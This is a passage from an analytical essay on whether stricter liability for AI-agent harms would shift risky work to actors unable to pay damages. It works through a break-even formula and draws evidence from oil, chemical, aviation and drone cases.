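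Evidence from environmental violations gives little reason to expect that concern for its reputation would stop a well-known company from handing dangerous work to a shell company. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost market value after breaking environmental laws, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties, which leaves little sign of a separate reputational loss. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty on average.

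*Effects of harmful environmental events on reputations of firms* examined 73 events involving electricity and oil companies between 1970 and 1992. The events caused ill will but did not affect the quality of the companies' products, and the stock market showed no significant overall response. The study concludes that markets punish companies only for harming customers or suppliers. Accidents with AI agents could be different because an agent that wrecks an outsider's database might also wreck a customer's, so customers may treat the accident as a sign of a bad product.

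Small parties may also be unable to supply what large companies withdraw. An agent that depends on a costly model or on special access to other firms' systems may have no substitute, although open-weight models make some of its abilities available to anyone. According to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), liability is likely to create new barriers to entry, and scholars expect AI to tend towards natural monopoly anyway. If so, liability might leave the market with fewer and larger companies, though people could still run models they had already downloaded.

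### A break-even test

To find how much displacement would cancel out the benefit of liability, suppose companies run *N* tasks, each with expected harm *h₀*. Liability leads them to drop a share *d* of the tasks and lowers the expected harm of each remaining task to *h₁*. A fraction *s* of the dropped tasks moves to judgment-proof actors, with expected harm *h<sub>J</sub>* per task.

Before the change, total expected harm is *Nh₀*. Afterwards, the companies cause *N(1 − d)h₁* and the judgment-proof actors cause *Nsdh<sub>J</sub>*. Total harm falls only if

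*s < [h₀ − (1 − d)h₁] / (d h<sub>J</sub>)*

The numerator is the reduction in the companies' harm per original task, and the denominator is the harm that would be added if every dropped task reappeared.

Suppose companies run 100,000 tasks at $10 of expected harm each, or $1,000,000 in total. After the law changes, they drop 20,000 tasks and reduce the expected harm from the other 80,000 to $6 each, or $480,000 in total. This reduces expected harm by $520,000. If judgment-proof actors cause $30 of expected harm per task, they would have to take on about 17,300 of the 20,000 dropped tasks, or 87%, to cancel that reduction. If they cause $60 per task, the share falls to about 43%.

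The table shows how the threshold changes with the other figures. Expected harm starts at $10 per task in every row. All these numbers are invented.

| Companies' harm per task after the change | Share of tasks dropped | Judgment-proof actors' harm per task | Total harm falls if less than this share of dropped tasks reappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 20% | $30 | 87% |
| $6 | 20% | $60 | 43% |
| $6 | 50% | $30 | 47% |
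| $10 | 20% | $30 | 33% |

In the last row, liability makes companies withdraw some tasks but doesn't make the remaining ones safer, so the threshold is the companies' harm per task divided by the judgment-proof actors' harm per task. The first section's threshold of one-fifth is an example. Displacement is less of a threat when companies respond mainly by improving their safeguards than when they respond mainly by withdrawing.

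Harm per remaining task can also fall because companies drop their most dangerous tasks. Suppose 80,000 of the tasks carried $6 of expected harm each and the other 20,000 carried $26, for the same average of $10. A company that dropped the dangerous ones would lower its average to $6 without taking any more care. If judgment-proof actors caused five times as much harm on the dropped tasks, they would cause $130 of harm per task, and the threshold would fall to 20%. *h<sub>J</sub>* should therefore be the harm per task from the tasks that move, which may be much higher than the harm from the average hobbyist's task.

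The test also assumes that the rule does not change the harm from tasks that judgment-proof actors were already running.

The test counts only harm, so it leaves out the benefits of tasks that disappear and the cost of extra care. In the main example, if none of the 20,000 dropped tasks reappeared, the law would easily pass the test. But if each of those tasks had been worth $50 to users after all other costs, society would lose $1,000,000 in benefits, more than the $520,000 reduction in harm.

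## Evidence from oil, chemicals and other hazardous industries

The break-even test depends on how many of the dropped tasks judgment-proof actors take up and how much harm those actors cause. AI agents are too new for good figures on either. But economists have looked for similar shifts in oil drilling, oil shipping and chemical manufacturing, where one accident can cost more than a firm is worth.

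### The growth of small firms in hazardous industries

In 1973, the US company Allied Chemical handed production of its pesticide Kepone to a small firm owned by two of its former employees. Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, report that Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant and that its emissions sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined the firm $3.8 million, but the firm was worth only $32 by then and never paid. Allied was also illegally discharging Kepone into the same river as the firm.

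Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, tested whether liability had encouraged this kind of arrangement across the US economy. They analysed the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980, when US liability law was changing quickly, focusing on workplace hazards that cause disease many years after exposure, because a small firm can close before anyone sues. Entry was strongest in the industries with the highest potential liability. According to *Liability and organizational choice*, by Richard Brooks, Ringleb and Wiggins concluded that attempts to evade liability had raised the number of small US corporations by roughly 20%.

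This is evidence on whether others take over the risky work that large companies give up. It is weak evidence on whether the newcomers were less careful, because the study counted firms and not accidents.

The new firms may also have formed for reasons other than evading liability. Hamilton's *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules* (1998) shows that stricter liability can increase the number of firms even when all of them can pay for the harm they cause. In Hamilton's example, an accident at a firm producing *y* units costs *b + βy²*, so the damage rises steeply with the firm's size. A firm that pays for its accidents has the lowest cost per unit when it produces *√(b/β)* units. If a change in the law quadruples *β*, that output halves. Existing firms shrink, and new ones fill the gap unless total output also falls by half.

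All the firms in this model take efficient care, and stricter liability makes them safer. So a growing number of small firms could be a sign that liability is working well. To tell whether it is, researchers need to know if the new firms could pay for their accidents, which a count of firms can't show.

### Oil tankers after the *Exxon Valdez*

Oil companies seem to have done the opposite of what Ringleb and Wiggins would predict. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The Act raised shipowners' liability from $150 to $1,200 per ton of vessel, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem*. It also allowed states to set their own rules, and 20 of the 23 coastal states put no limit on liability.

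Many people expected large, responsible carriers to give way to single-ship companies with few assets. An association of tanker owners warned Congress of this, and President Bush raised a similar concern when signing the Act. Brooks checked this prediction against government records of who carried crude oil by water within the United States. The "majors" in the table are about 20 of the largest oil companies.

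| Year | Total shipped (million tons) | Carried by the majors | Carried by others | Majors' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 181.8 | 52.4 | 129.4 | 28.8% |
| 1990 | 176.2 | 109.5 | 66.7 | 62.2% |
| 1996 | 128.1 | 85.5 | 42.6 | 66.7% |

Brooks explains the shift with a numerical example. A company can do a risky job itself or hire a supplier that takes less care and could pay only about half the damages from an accident. If no court can make the company pay the rest, hiring the supplier raises the two firms' combined expected profit from 79 to 86. But the company does better to do the job itself if it has more than a 70% chance of having to pay what the supplier can't. If the damages double, that threshold falls to about 57%, because the supplier's carelessness becomes more expensive.

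The same example supports the displacement claim if the company can't be made to pay for the supplier's accidents, because doubling the damages then raises its gain from hiring the supplier from 7 to 17. So stricter liability can either increase or reduce the outsourcing of risky work, depending on whether the company remains responsible for that work.

Oil companies had reason to think they would remain responsible for spills. Florida, for example, made the owner of the cargo liable for cleanup costs that the shipowner did not pay. A New York court later held that an oil broker could be liable because it had chosen how the oil was delivered. Brooks adds that a spill could damage an oil company's reputation even if another firm owned the ship. The studies of reputational penalties in the previous section give some reason to doubt that this matters much.

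The sudden jump in the table is a little suspicious, because the majors' share more than doubled in 1990 but the Act became law only in August of that year. Companies may have started to reorganise soon after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, or the way the records listed operators may have changed. Brooks found similar results with other lists of large companies, but those checks used the same records.

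The majors' ships may also have had less money behind them than the table suggests, because Brooks counts subsidiaries as part of the majors. After the Act, many companies moved their US shipping into separate subsidiaries, often with unrelated names. Exxon's shipping business became SeaRiver, although Exxon denied trying to avoid liability. If courts respected the separation, a spill victim might have had fewer assets to collect from than before.

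The table also leaves out imports. US law restricts foreign-owned companies from shipping oil between US ports, so the poorly funded foreign tankers that people worried about would mostly have carried imports. Jin and Kite-Powell (1999) note that foreign independent tankers carried 70% of imports. Brooks cites a 1992 industry report that found early signs of importers choosing better ships, but it counted ship visits rather than the amount of oil.

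Some companies did leave the tanker business. Ashland Oil sold its Great Lakes tanker business because of the new law, and Amoco gave up tankers too. Other shipowners delayed the Act's requirement to prove they could pay for a spill. They could apply again under the old rules by changing a ship's operator. Applications rose from about 124 in a normal month to 615 in December 1994.

Total shipments fell by 30% between 1989 and 1996, which Brooks attributes partly to liability raising shipping prices. Some of the shipping therefore probably stopped, and much of the rest moved towards companies with more money.

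### Toxic spills under strict liability and negligence

US states offer a more direct comparison between strict liability and negligence. The federal Superfund law makes polluters strictly liable for cleaning up the most dangerous waste sites, and most states have their own laws for other sites. These state laws imposed strict liability in 27 states in 1987 and in 40 by 1995. The others relied on negligence.

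*Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (Alberini and Austin, 1998) compared the number of chemical spills each state reported during those years. States with strict liability generally had 30% to 70% more spills than states with negligence, even after accounting for the number of small and large plants. Accounting for each state's mix of industries eliminated the difference for industrial solvents, but not for ammonia and chlorine.

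The spills also came from different kinds of plants under the two liability rules. Under strict liability, a state with 1% more small plants (fewer than 20 workers) had about 1.1% more acid spills, while the number of larger plants made no clear difference. Under negligence, states with more large plants had more acid spills, but states with more small plants did not.

This is what we would expect if large companies had passed their riskiest work to small ones. But it could also happen without any work moving, because strict liability may have given small firms that can't pay damages in full less reason to be careful than negligence did, as Shavell's model predicts.

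Alberini and Austin point out that small plants made up about the same share of all plants in both groups of states. Nationally, their share rose only from 67% to 70% over the period. This makes it unlikely that many new small firms were formed, although existing small firms could still have taken on more dangerous work.

The 1999 paper came to a different conclusion about the overall effect of strict liability. It measured injuries from spills, and at first the results looked even worse for strict liability, with more than twice as many injuries in states that used it as in similar states that used negligence. Allowing for permanent differences between states reduced the gap to about 40%.

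But states with many past spills and injuries were also more likely to adopt strict liability, so the law could appear to cause the accidents that had led to its adoption. The result reversed when Alberini and Austin accounted for each state's likelihood of adopting strict liability. They estimated that a state with strict liability would have roughly half as many injuries as a comparable state without it. Among states that already had strict liability, injuries fell by only about 10% over five years.

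The difference between small and large plants remained. Under strict liability, a 1% increase in the number of small plants was associated with a 1.24% increase in injuries, while the number of large plants had no clear effect. Under negligence, a 1% increase in the number of large plants was associated with a 1.73% increase in injuries. The abstract of a later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* suggests that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes under strict liability, though their number did not necessarily grow.

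The correction in the 1999 paper is probably an improvement, since ignoring why states change their laws is a serious mistake. But it predicts which states would adopt strict liability partly from past spills and injuries, which probably also help to predict later accidents directly. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain.

The results on plant size are weaker still. Both papers use totals for whole states, so they can't show which firm caused a spill or whether it could pay. A plant with ten workers might belong to a rich company. States with many small plants also tend to have many large ones, which makes their effects hard to separate. In the 1998 results for acid spills under negligence, more small plants appear to prevent spills, which is hard to believe.

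These papers at least show that strict liability could make a state safer overall while leaving small firms responsible for a larger share of the remaining accidents.

### Subsidiaries whose parents no longer have to pay

Better evidence on care comes from *United States v. Bestfoods*, a 1998 Supreme Court decision that reduced parent companies' liability. The case concerned when a parent must pay under Superfund to clean up a site if its subsidiary has run out of money. Akey and Appel (2020) studied the decision in *The Limits of Limited Liability*.

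Before *Bestfoods*, some federal courts could hold a parent company liable because it controlled the subsidiary, or even because it had the power to do so. Others usually required abuse of the corporate structure, such as fraud. *Bestfoods* rejected the broader tests and made a parent liable only if there was such abuse or if the parent had directly operated the polluting facility.

The decision therefore changed the law for about half the plants in the study and left it much the same for the others. Akey and Appel compared the two groups using EPA data from 1994 to 2003 on 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 plants each. Their comparisons were between plants with the same parent and between plants that used the same chemicals, which helps to rule out company-wide or chemical-specific changes as explanations for the results.

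In the five years after *Bestfoods*, toxic emissions into the ground rose by 5% to 9% at plants whose parent companies had gained liability protection, relative to other plants. These emissions included waste in landfills and leaks onto land, which are the main targets of Superfund cleanups.

The increase seems to have come from less effort to prevent pollution. Changes to equipment and production processes that reduce pollution became 15% to 17% less common, but Akey and Appel found no similar fall in cheaper measures such as better record keeping. They also found no significant change in output or employment, so the plants were apparently making about as much as before while spending less on keeping chemicals out of the ground.

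This supports the idea that people take less care when they have less to lose. It doesn't test whether activity moves to new firms, because the same plants were doing the same work.

The increase in pollution was concentrated among subsidiaries in weaker financial condition, which were the most likely to leave their parent companies with liabilities to pay, and among subsidiaries whose parents already had environmental liabilities or were close to financial distress. *Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling* (Bellon and Boualam, 2024) similarly finds that oil and gas firms pollute more intensively as their finances worsen. This fits the earlier prediction that firms running out of cash will cut spending on safety.

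The study relies on emissions that the companies reported themselves, although the EPA audits these reports and can punish false ones. Nearly 85% of the observations showed no ground emissions, so the average increase depends on a minority of cases. The plants that gained protection had also been doing more to reduce pollution before the decision, which may have left them more room to scale back those efforts.

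*Bestfoods* also reduced liability, while the displacement claim is about the effects of increasing it. Restoring parent companies' liability would probably reverse some of the damage, but companies might respond in other ways, such as selling the subsidiary.

### Making small oil producers buy cover

Texas provides evidence on what happens when firms can no longer use bankruptcy to escape liability. In 2001, the state passed a law requiring all oil and gas producers to have financial cover for environmental damage, usually a bond. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) explains that insurers price this cover according to a producer's safety record and ability to pay for damage.

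Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to study the effects of the bond requirement. It applied to each producer when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. Regulators had assigned the renewal months and producers could not change them, so Boomhower could compare firms that already needed a bond with similar firms that did not need one yet.

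The *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* shows that the smallest fifth of producers each had less than about $27,000 in annual revenue. In the year the rule took effect, 28.3% of these firms left the industry, up from 16.5% the year before. The exit rate for the largest fifth stayed at about 7%. Across all producers, the rate rose from 9.2% to 14.9%.

A fall in oil prices or some other national event could have driven small firms out, so Boomhower also compared Texas with Louisiana. Relative to Louisiana, the exit rate in Texas rose by 7.5 percentage points. That is slightly more than the estimates from Texas alone, so a national event is an unlikely explanation.

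Some of the small firms' work went to other companies. Among the smallest 60% of producers, 15.6% of leases (rights to operate wells on a piece of land) changed hands that year, compared with 9.0% in neighbouring years. The difference was larger for their best leases, at 12.8% compared with 3.9%. These figures exclude transfers between related companies.

The smallest 80% of producers also cut their output by about 5% when the requirement began to apply to them. Boomhower found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some expensive production stopped, and some of it may have cost society more than it was worth.

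Environmental results also improved. Orphan wells, which have no solvent owner to clean them up, fell from about 16 a month to about three among firms leaving the industry. Violations of water protection rules fell by about a third among smaller producers, while large producers showed no clear change. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases from a well, fell by about two-thirds in Texas, or by about half relative to Louisiana.

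It is hard to say how much of this came from people becoming more careful. According to the American Economic Association, practices improved, but the firms with the worst records also left. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to particular firms, so the blowout figures can't separate the two effects.

This is the strongest evidence here that judgment-proof firms can keep work because they don't bear its full cost. Once they had to buy insurance, some of the work moved to companies with more money. But Texas did not increase liability while leaving small firms uninsured, so the study doesn't show how much work large companies would have given up in that case, or whether small firms would have taken it.

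The rule did not solve the problem permanently either. Mother Jones (2025) reports more than 10,000 orphan wells in an article on abandoned wells in Texas. Marketplace's *Texas bill aims to prevent more orphan wells* (2025) describes a new bill to make companies take more responsibility for inactive wells before they become orphans.

### Selling wells before the cleanup

An owner can also avoid a cleanup by selling the asset first. When an oil or gas well stops producing, someone has to plug it to prevent leaks. Plugging typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*.

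Suppose a well will earn another $30,000 and then cost $100,000 to plug. A rich company that keeps it loses $70,000. A buyer with no other assets could collect the $30,000, pay it out to its owners and go bankrupt before the plugging is due. The rich company would gain by giving the well away, or even by paying the buyer anything less than $70,000 to take it.

In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman looked for this pattern in actual well sales. Their data came from California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026). Wells changed hands often, especially low-revenue wells, which were also especially likely to go to firms with less revenue.

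After a sale, wells produced about as much as similar wells that had not been sold, but their new owners were less likely to plug them. Production would probably have risen if the buyers had been much better at getting oil out of old wells. The buyers might still have run the wells more cheaply, so avoiding the cleanup may not have been the only reason for the sales.

This is clear evidence that risky assets move to firms less likely to deal with the consequences. It is weaker evidence about the effect of changing the law, because the sales did not follow a switch to strict liability. Sellers may also know things about a well that researchers can't observe, such as how hard it will be to plug. If they sell the worst wells first, some of those wells would have gone unplugged for longer under any owner.

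A rough equivalent of an old well for an AI company might be an ageing product with many users and a known security problem, although an agent, unlike a well, can be switched off. Selling the product to a small company would pass on the risk without anyone having to build a new agent.

### Movement compared with less care

There is stronger evidence that firms take less care when they have less to lose than that strict liability shifts work to such firms. The *Bestfoods* ruling reduced parent companies' liability but left the plants in place, and pollution rose. In Texas, small oil producers' environmental records improved when they had to buy insurance, although some of the improvement came from the worst firms leaving the industry.

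The evidence is mixed on whether risky work moves to financially weaker firms. Armitage and colleagues show wells moving to weaker firms, while Boomhower shows production moving to stronger ones after an insurance requirement. Neither study tests what happens when a legislature only increases liability. Ringleb and Wiggins come closer, but they counted firms without showing why the firms appeared. Alberini and Austin compare the relevant legal rules but can't distinguish riskier work from less careful work. Brooks found that the major oil companies carried more oil after liability increased, at least between US ports.

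None of these studies measures the share of dropped work that reappears with judgment-proof actors, which is the most important number in the break-even test. The Texas data do give a rough idea of how much more harm such actors might cause. In the three years before the bond rule affected firms leaving the industry, the smallest 80% of those firms left about 0.089 orphan wells per lease, about five times the 0.017 left by the largest 20%.

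If that ratio applied to all the harm, and companies dropped some work without making the rest safer, total harm would rise if more than about 19% of the dropped work moved to small firms. This estimate is very uncertain. The threshold falls to about 8% with one year of data instead of three, and rises to about 30% with five. Small producers also tended to operate poorer wells, which owners of any size may have been more likely to abandon.

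## Evidence from small aircraft and drones

Oil wells and chemical plants are expensive, so even the small parties in those industries were businesses. But individuals can build a small aircraft at home or buy a drone in a shop, so these cases are closer to that of a hobbyist running an AI agent.

### The collapse of light-aircraft production

US courts introduced strict liability for aircraft manufacturers. *General Aviation* (2001), a review by the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reports that the California Supreme Court ruled in 1963 that a company could be liable for a defective product without proof of negligence, and that other courts soon followed. An industry study found that claims and legal defence cost makers of small aircraft and their parts $24 million in 1976 and $210 million in 1986.

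Over roughly the same period, US manufacturers' shipments of general aviation aircraft (civil aircraft not flown by airlines) fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. By the end of 1986, Beech and Cessna had closed most of their production lines for single-engine piston planes, the small propeller planes that many private pilots fly. A third manufacturer, Piper, had sought bankruptcy protection.

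Tarry and Truitt (1995), in *Rhetoric and Reality*, show that these companies' total billings rose while single-engine production plummeted, because they moved into business aircraft. Those planes led to fewer lawsuits, because professional pilots fly them, and had better profit margins. This fits the first step in the displacement claim, that solvent companies drop the work most likely to get them sued, although the better margins alone might have been reason enough to move.

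### Whether liability caused the collapse

In 1987, the three manufacturers said that liability cost them $70,000 to $100,000 for each plane they built. Tarry and Truitt explain that this figure is misleading because the insurance also covers planes already sold. Suppose a company pays $20 million a year for insurance, builds 200 planes and has 100,000 older ones still in service. That is $100,000 per new plane, but nearly all of the money covers the older ones. Spread over the whole fleet, the premium is about $200 per plane per year.

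A company still faces claims over its old planes if it stops building new ones, so the liability cost that should discourage it from building another plane is the claims it expects over that plane's life. GAO's figures give a rough estimate of this cost: $210 million divided by a fleet of about 200,000 is roughly $1,000 per plane per year, or $30,000 over 30 years. That is much less than the manufacturers' figure, but more than a quarter of the average price of a new single-engine piston plane in 1990, nearly $112,000.

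There were plenty of other reasons for sales to fall:

- **Overproduction.** Tarry and Truitt argue that dealers bought planes in the late 1970s to resell at inflated prices. Flight schools also ordered extra planes because veterans were rushing to use training subsidies that they feared would end.
- **Fuel prices and recession.** Fuel prices shot up in 1979, the prime lending rate reached 19% in 1981, and the economy shrank in 1982.
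- **Durable used planes.** A small plane can last 30 years or more, and the boom had left thousands of fairly new ones for sale. GAO's experts said that new models offered no important advances over them.
- **Taxes.** Congress repealed a tax credit that had made planes cheaper for businesses.

Annual shipments had already fallen to about 4,300 by 1982, which suggests that the recession and the glut caused much of the early decline. The tax change came too late to explain it, since Congress didn't repeal the credit until 1986. A similar bust had also cut production from nearly 16,000 planes in 1966 to under 8,000 in 1970, well before liability costs peaked.

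Recession doesn't explain why production kept falling while the economy grew in the mid-1980s, but used planes and liability both might. The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) called the cost of liability the most significant deterrent to rebuilding the industry. Tarry and Truitt conclude that liability was not the most important cause of the decline, but made it deeper and perhaps longer. Their conclusion seems about right given the timing.

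### What happened when Congress reduced liability

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 stopped people from suing a manufacturer over an accident that happened more than 18 years after it delivered the plane. Each new part has its own 18-year limit. Since the average plane in the fleet was about 27 years old, this removed a large share of the claims against manufacturers. One large manufacturer told GAO that its open lawsuits had fallen from around 900 in the early 1980s to about 80.

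Shipments tripled to 2,816 by 2000, and Cessna started making single-engine piston planes again. GAO's experts thought the Act had contributed more than anything else to the recovery in manufacturing. But the economy was also booming, and businesses had begun buying shares in jets. State and local governments also gave Cessna free land and $20 million in cash for its new factory, according to Tarry and Truitt. Shipments in 2000 were still only about 16% of their 1978 level.

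The Act also seems to have led owners to fly somewhat less and take fewer risks when they did fly. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the 18-year cut-off to study how aircraft owners behaved. The manufacturers had sold these planes long ago and no longer controlled them, so any change in accidents when a plane turned 18 would probably come from its owner or pilot. Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a blog post about the study, reports that the end of manufacturers' liability was associated with a fall of about 13.6% in the probability of an accident.

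Making a rich manufacturer pay can lead users of its product to take less care. The effect may be smaller for AI agents. A pilot who crashes is often also the victim, and pilots or their families could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer for a crash in an old plane. The patient in the clinic example would not have received compensation in any case.

### How many people built their own planes

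US rules allow people to fly a plane they built themselves if they did more than half of the fabrication and assembly for their own education or recreation. Most builders now start from a commercial kit. From 1989 to 1992, kit-built planes accounted for more new single-engine registrations than planes from traditional manufacturers did, according to GAO.

*Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) is the closest thing to a direct test of displacement to individuals. Nelson and Drews found all three links of the displacement claim in one market: liability expenses raised the price of factory-built planes, the higher prices increased sales of homebuilt planes, and homebuilt planes had higher accident and fatality rates.

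The number of homebuilts was fairly small, though. AVweb's *Homebuilding on the Rise* cites an estimate from the Experimental Aircraft Association, which represents amateur builders, that about 1,000 new homebuilts have joined the register each year since the late 1980s. Annual factory shipments fell by about 17,000 between 1978 and 1994. Even if liability had caused the entire fall and all the homebuilding, homebuilts would have replaced only about 6% of the lost factory planes.

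That percentage depends on the starting point, because 1978 was a boom year. Compared with the slump of 1970, annual shipments were down by only about 7,000, which raises the share to 14%. The National Academies note that the US had exported at least 30% of its production. Leaving out exports would raise the share to about 8% measured from 1978 and about 20% measured from 1970. But people were building planes at home before the liability crisis, so these percentages probably overstate displacement.

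Kit building did not decline either after the Act reduced manufacturers' liability. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *General Aviation and Air Taxi Number of Active Aircraft by Aircraft Type* shows that the number of active amateur-built aircraft increased from 6,171 in 1993 to 16,858 in 1999. These are survey estimates with suspiciously large jumps from year to year, but the upward trend is clear. AVweb's *Where Have All the Homebuilts Gone?* explains that registrations later fell because owners failed to re-register old aircraft, while builders kept finishing about 1,000 new ones a year. Builders registered nearly 1,200 in 2019, according to AVweb's *Homebuilt Registrations Grew in 2019*.

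This doesn't refute Nelson and Drews. The Act left manufacturers fully liable for a new plane's first 18 years, and the average price of a factory-built piston plane kept rising, from $162,000 in 1994 to $220,000 in 1999. Buyers who wanted something cheaper therefore still had a reason to build their own. But Tarry and Truitt point out that many kits also performed better than factory planes and gave owners more choice of equipment, so some people would have built them regardless of the law.

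### How dangerous the homebuilt planes were

*The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012), a study by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), compared amateur-built aircraft with similar factory-built ones used for personal and business flights. The table gives the figures for 2010.

| | Amateur-built | Comparable factory-built |
|---|---|---|
| Active aircraft | 21,300 | 131,700 |
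| Hours flown | 0.9 million | 7.7 million |
| Accidents per 100,000 hours | 21.17 | 9.49 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours | 5.27 | 1.56 |
| Accidents per 1,000 aircraft | 9.07 | 5.54 |
| Fatal accidents per 1,000 aircraft | 2.26 | 0.91 |

Amateur-built aircraft had more than twice as many accidents per flight hour as the factory-built group, and more than three times as many fatal accidents. The gap per aircraft is smaller because owners fly amateur-built aircraft less. The NTSB thinks its method probably overstates the factory-built group's accident rate, so the true gap may be wider.

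An amateur-built plane had about 1.6 times as many accidents per year as a factory-built one, and about 2.5 times as many fatal accidents. If liability had not made the remaining factory planes safer, homebuilts would have had to replace 61% of the lost planes to break even on accidents and 40% to break even on fatal accidents. The highest estimate above was that they replaced 20%. Displacement to home builders was therefore probably too small to make flying more dangerous overall, though this is only a rough guide because the accident rates come from long after the crisis.

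Another kind of substitution may have mattered more. Many pilots kept flying old planes instead of buying new ones. Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing of the factory-built fleet raised its accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. The break-even test doesn't count this effect because no work moved to a new supplier.

The accident rates are also weak evidence about whether home builders were careless. People who fly planes they built have a strong reason to build them well, even if they couldn't pay damages. The NTSB found that pilots of amateur-built aircraft had at least as much total flying experience as other pilots, and that structural failures were uncommon. The main problems were engine failure and loss of control in flight, which each accounted for about 23% of amateur-built accidents, compared with about 14% of factory-built accidents.

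Many accidents happened while pilots were still getting to know the aircraft. About 9% of the amateur-built aircraft that had accidents between 2001 and 2010 had flown for fewer than 10 hours, compared with 0.3% of factory-built aircraft. Of the 224 accidents in amateur-built aircraft in 2011, 14 happened on a new owner's first flight in a plane bought used. Official checks were light. An inspector looked over the finished plane and its paperwork once, and the builder certified that the flight tests were complete without having to show anyone the results.

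A careful amateur can be more dangerous than a large company, because the company has tested the product and knows how it behaves. Making amateurs pay for accidents would not give them that knowledge.

Homebuilts have become safer since then, but the gap remains. FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) reports that general aviation's fatal accident rate in 2024 was the lowest since the agency began tracking it in 2009, with particular improvement among amateur-built aircraft. AVweb's *Experimental Aircraft Show Improved Safety Stats* counts 37 fatal accidents in fiscal year 2024 in the experimental category, which includes amateur-built aircraft. Wood (2026), in *GA*, gives about 1.75 million flight hours in 2024 for experimental and special light-sport aircraft. These figures imply about 2.1 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, roughly three times the rate for general aviation as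 a whole. The two sources don't cover exactly the same aircraft or months, and the overall rate includes business jets with professional pilots.

### Suing the builder of a kit plane

Someone who builds their own plane can count as its manufacturer because US rules require them to do most of the work. AVweb's *Liability for Homebuilt Aircraft*, a guide to the law, explains that some courts would treat the builder as a manufacturer and others as an assembler. In either case, a victim normally has to prove that the builder was negligent, because the builder is usually not in the business of selling planes. Cessna, by contrast, could be held strictly liable for a defect, and a company that sells kits is strictly liable for defects in its design, instructions and parts.

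The victim must therefore work out whose mistake caused the crash. If the builder changed the design or used different materials, the kit company can argue that its product was not to blame. The 1997 crash that killed the singer John Denver shows how difficult this can be. Denver had recently bought the plane used and had only about half an hour of training in it. Investigators mainly blamed pilot error, but also noted that the original builder had put an unmarked fuel control behind the pilot's shoulder, where it was hard to reach.

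Kit companies have an advantage over established manufacturers because they have few old planes in service to generate claims. They were also poor targets for a lawsuit. AVweb's guide, from around 1999, says they normally operated without product liability insurance. They might own little more than plans and parts, so most lawyers would not take a case for a share of the winnings. Builders could buy insurance for flying the plane, but it normally didn't cover their building mistakes.

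For a passenger who moved from a factory-built plane to a homebuilt one, a claim against the builder was therefore harder to prove, and neither the builder nor the kit company was likely to have much money. The guide predicted that kit companies would become more worthwhile to sue as they grew and bought insurance. That would narrow the difference in what passengers could recover, without any change in the law.

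### Who pays for damage from a drone

People who build their own aircraft usually risk their own lives when they fly. A drone operator stands safely on the ground, so most of the danger falls on other people and their property, as it does with an AI agent.

A victim would usually sue the drone's operator first. The manufacturer may also be liable if a defect caused the accident. In the US, state law generally requires proof that the operator was negligent. Britain's Civil Aviation Act 1982 makes an aircraft's owner liable for damage on the ground without proof of negligence, and lawyers generally read this as including drones. Each EU country has its own liability rules, and Germany's make a drone's keeper strictly liable.

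The rules on insurance and identification differ too.

| | Compulsory liability insurance | Registration | Remote identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | None under federal rules for small drones | Drones of 250 grams or more, and lighter ones flown for work | Required for most registered drones since 2023 |
| UK | All drones flown for work, and any drone of 20 kilograms or more | Operators of drones of 250 grams or more, or 100 grams with a camera | Phased in from 2026 |
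| EU | Drones of 20 kilograms or more; most countries also require it for lighter ones | Operators of drones of 250 grams or more, and of most lighter ones with cameras | Required for most newer models since 2024 |

A British hobbyist with a one-kilogram drone can therefore be strictly liable for damage and have no insurance to pay for it. Germany requires insurance even for hobby drones. Comparing the two countries might show whether strict liability alone pushes drone flying towards people who can't pay, although the countries differ in many other ways.

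Another problem is that the operator may be a kilometre away when the drone hits something. Registration and remote identification help trace them. Registration links a number on the drone to a name, but that helps only if someone recovers the drone. With remote identification, the drone broadcasts an identifying code, its position, and the location of the operator or the take-off point during the flight. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone or receiver can pick up the signal, but in the US only the authorities can match the code to the owner's registration.

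These systems only work if someone is listening for the broadcast at the time, and a person planning to break the rules can fly an old or altered drone that broadcasts nothing. Identifying an operator also doesn't make them able to pay.

### DJI's flight limits

DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, used to build some precautions into its drones. Its software stopped them from taking off in or entering certain restricted areas, such as those around major airports, unless the operator obtained permission to unlock the area. In January 2025, DJI replaced these limits in the US with warnings that the operator can dismiss.

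DJI said it made the change to return control to operators, in line with the regulatory principle that they bear final responsibility for a flight. It also said that remote identification, introduced after its own system, gave the authorities the tools to enforce the rules. US regulators had never required the limits, and DJI had already made similar changes in several European countries.

None of these reasons was fear of being sued, and DJI kept selling its drones, so liability didn't drive it out of the market. But DJI, which has money to pay for damage, did hand a safety decision to users who may not. A rule that made DJI pay for collisions in restricted areas would have given it a reason to keep the limits.

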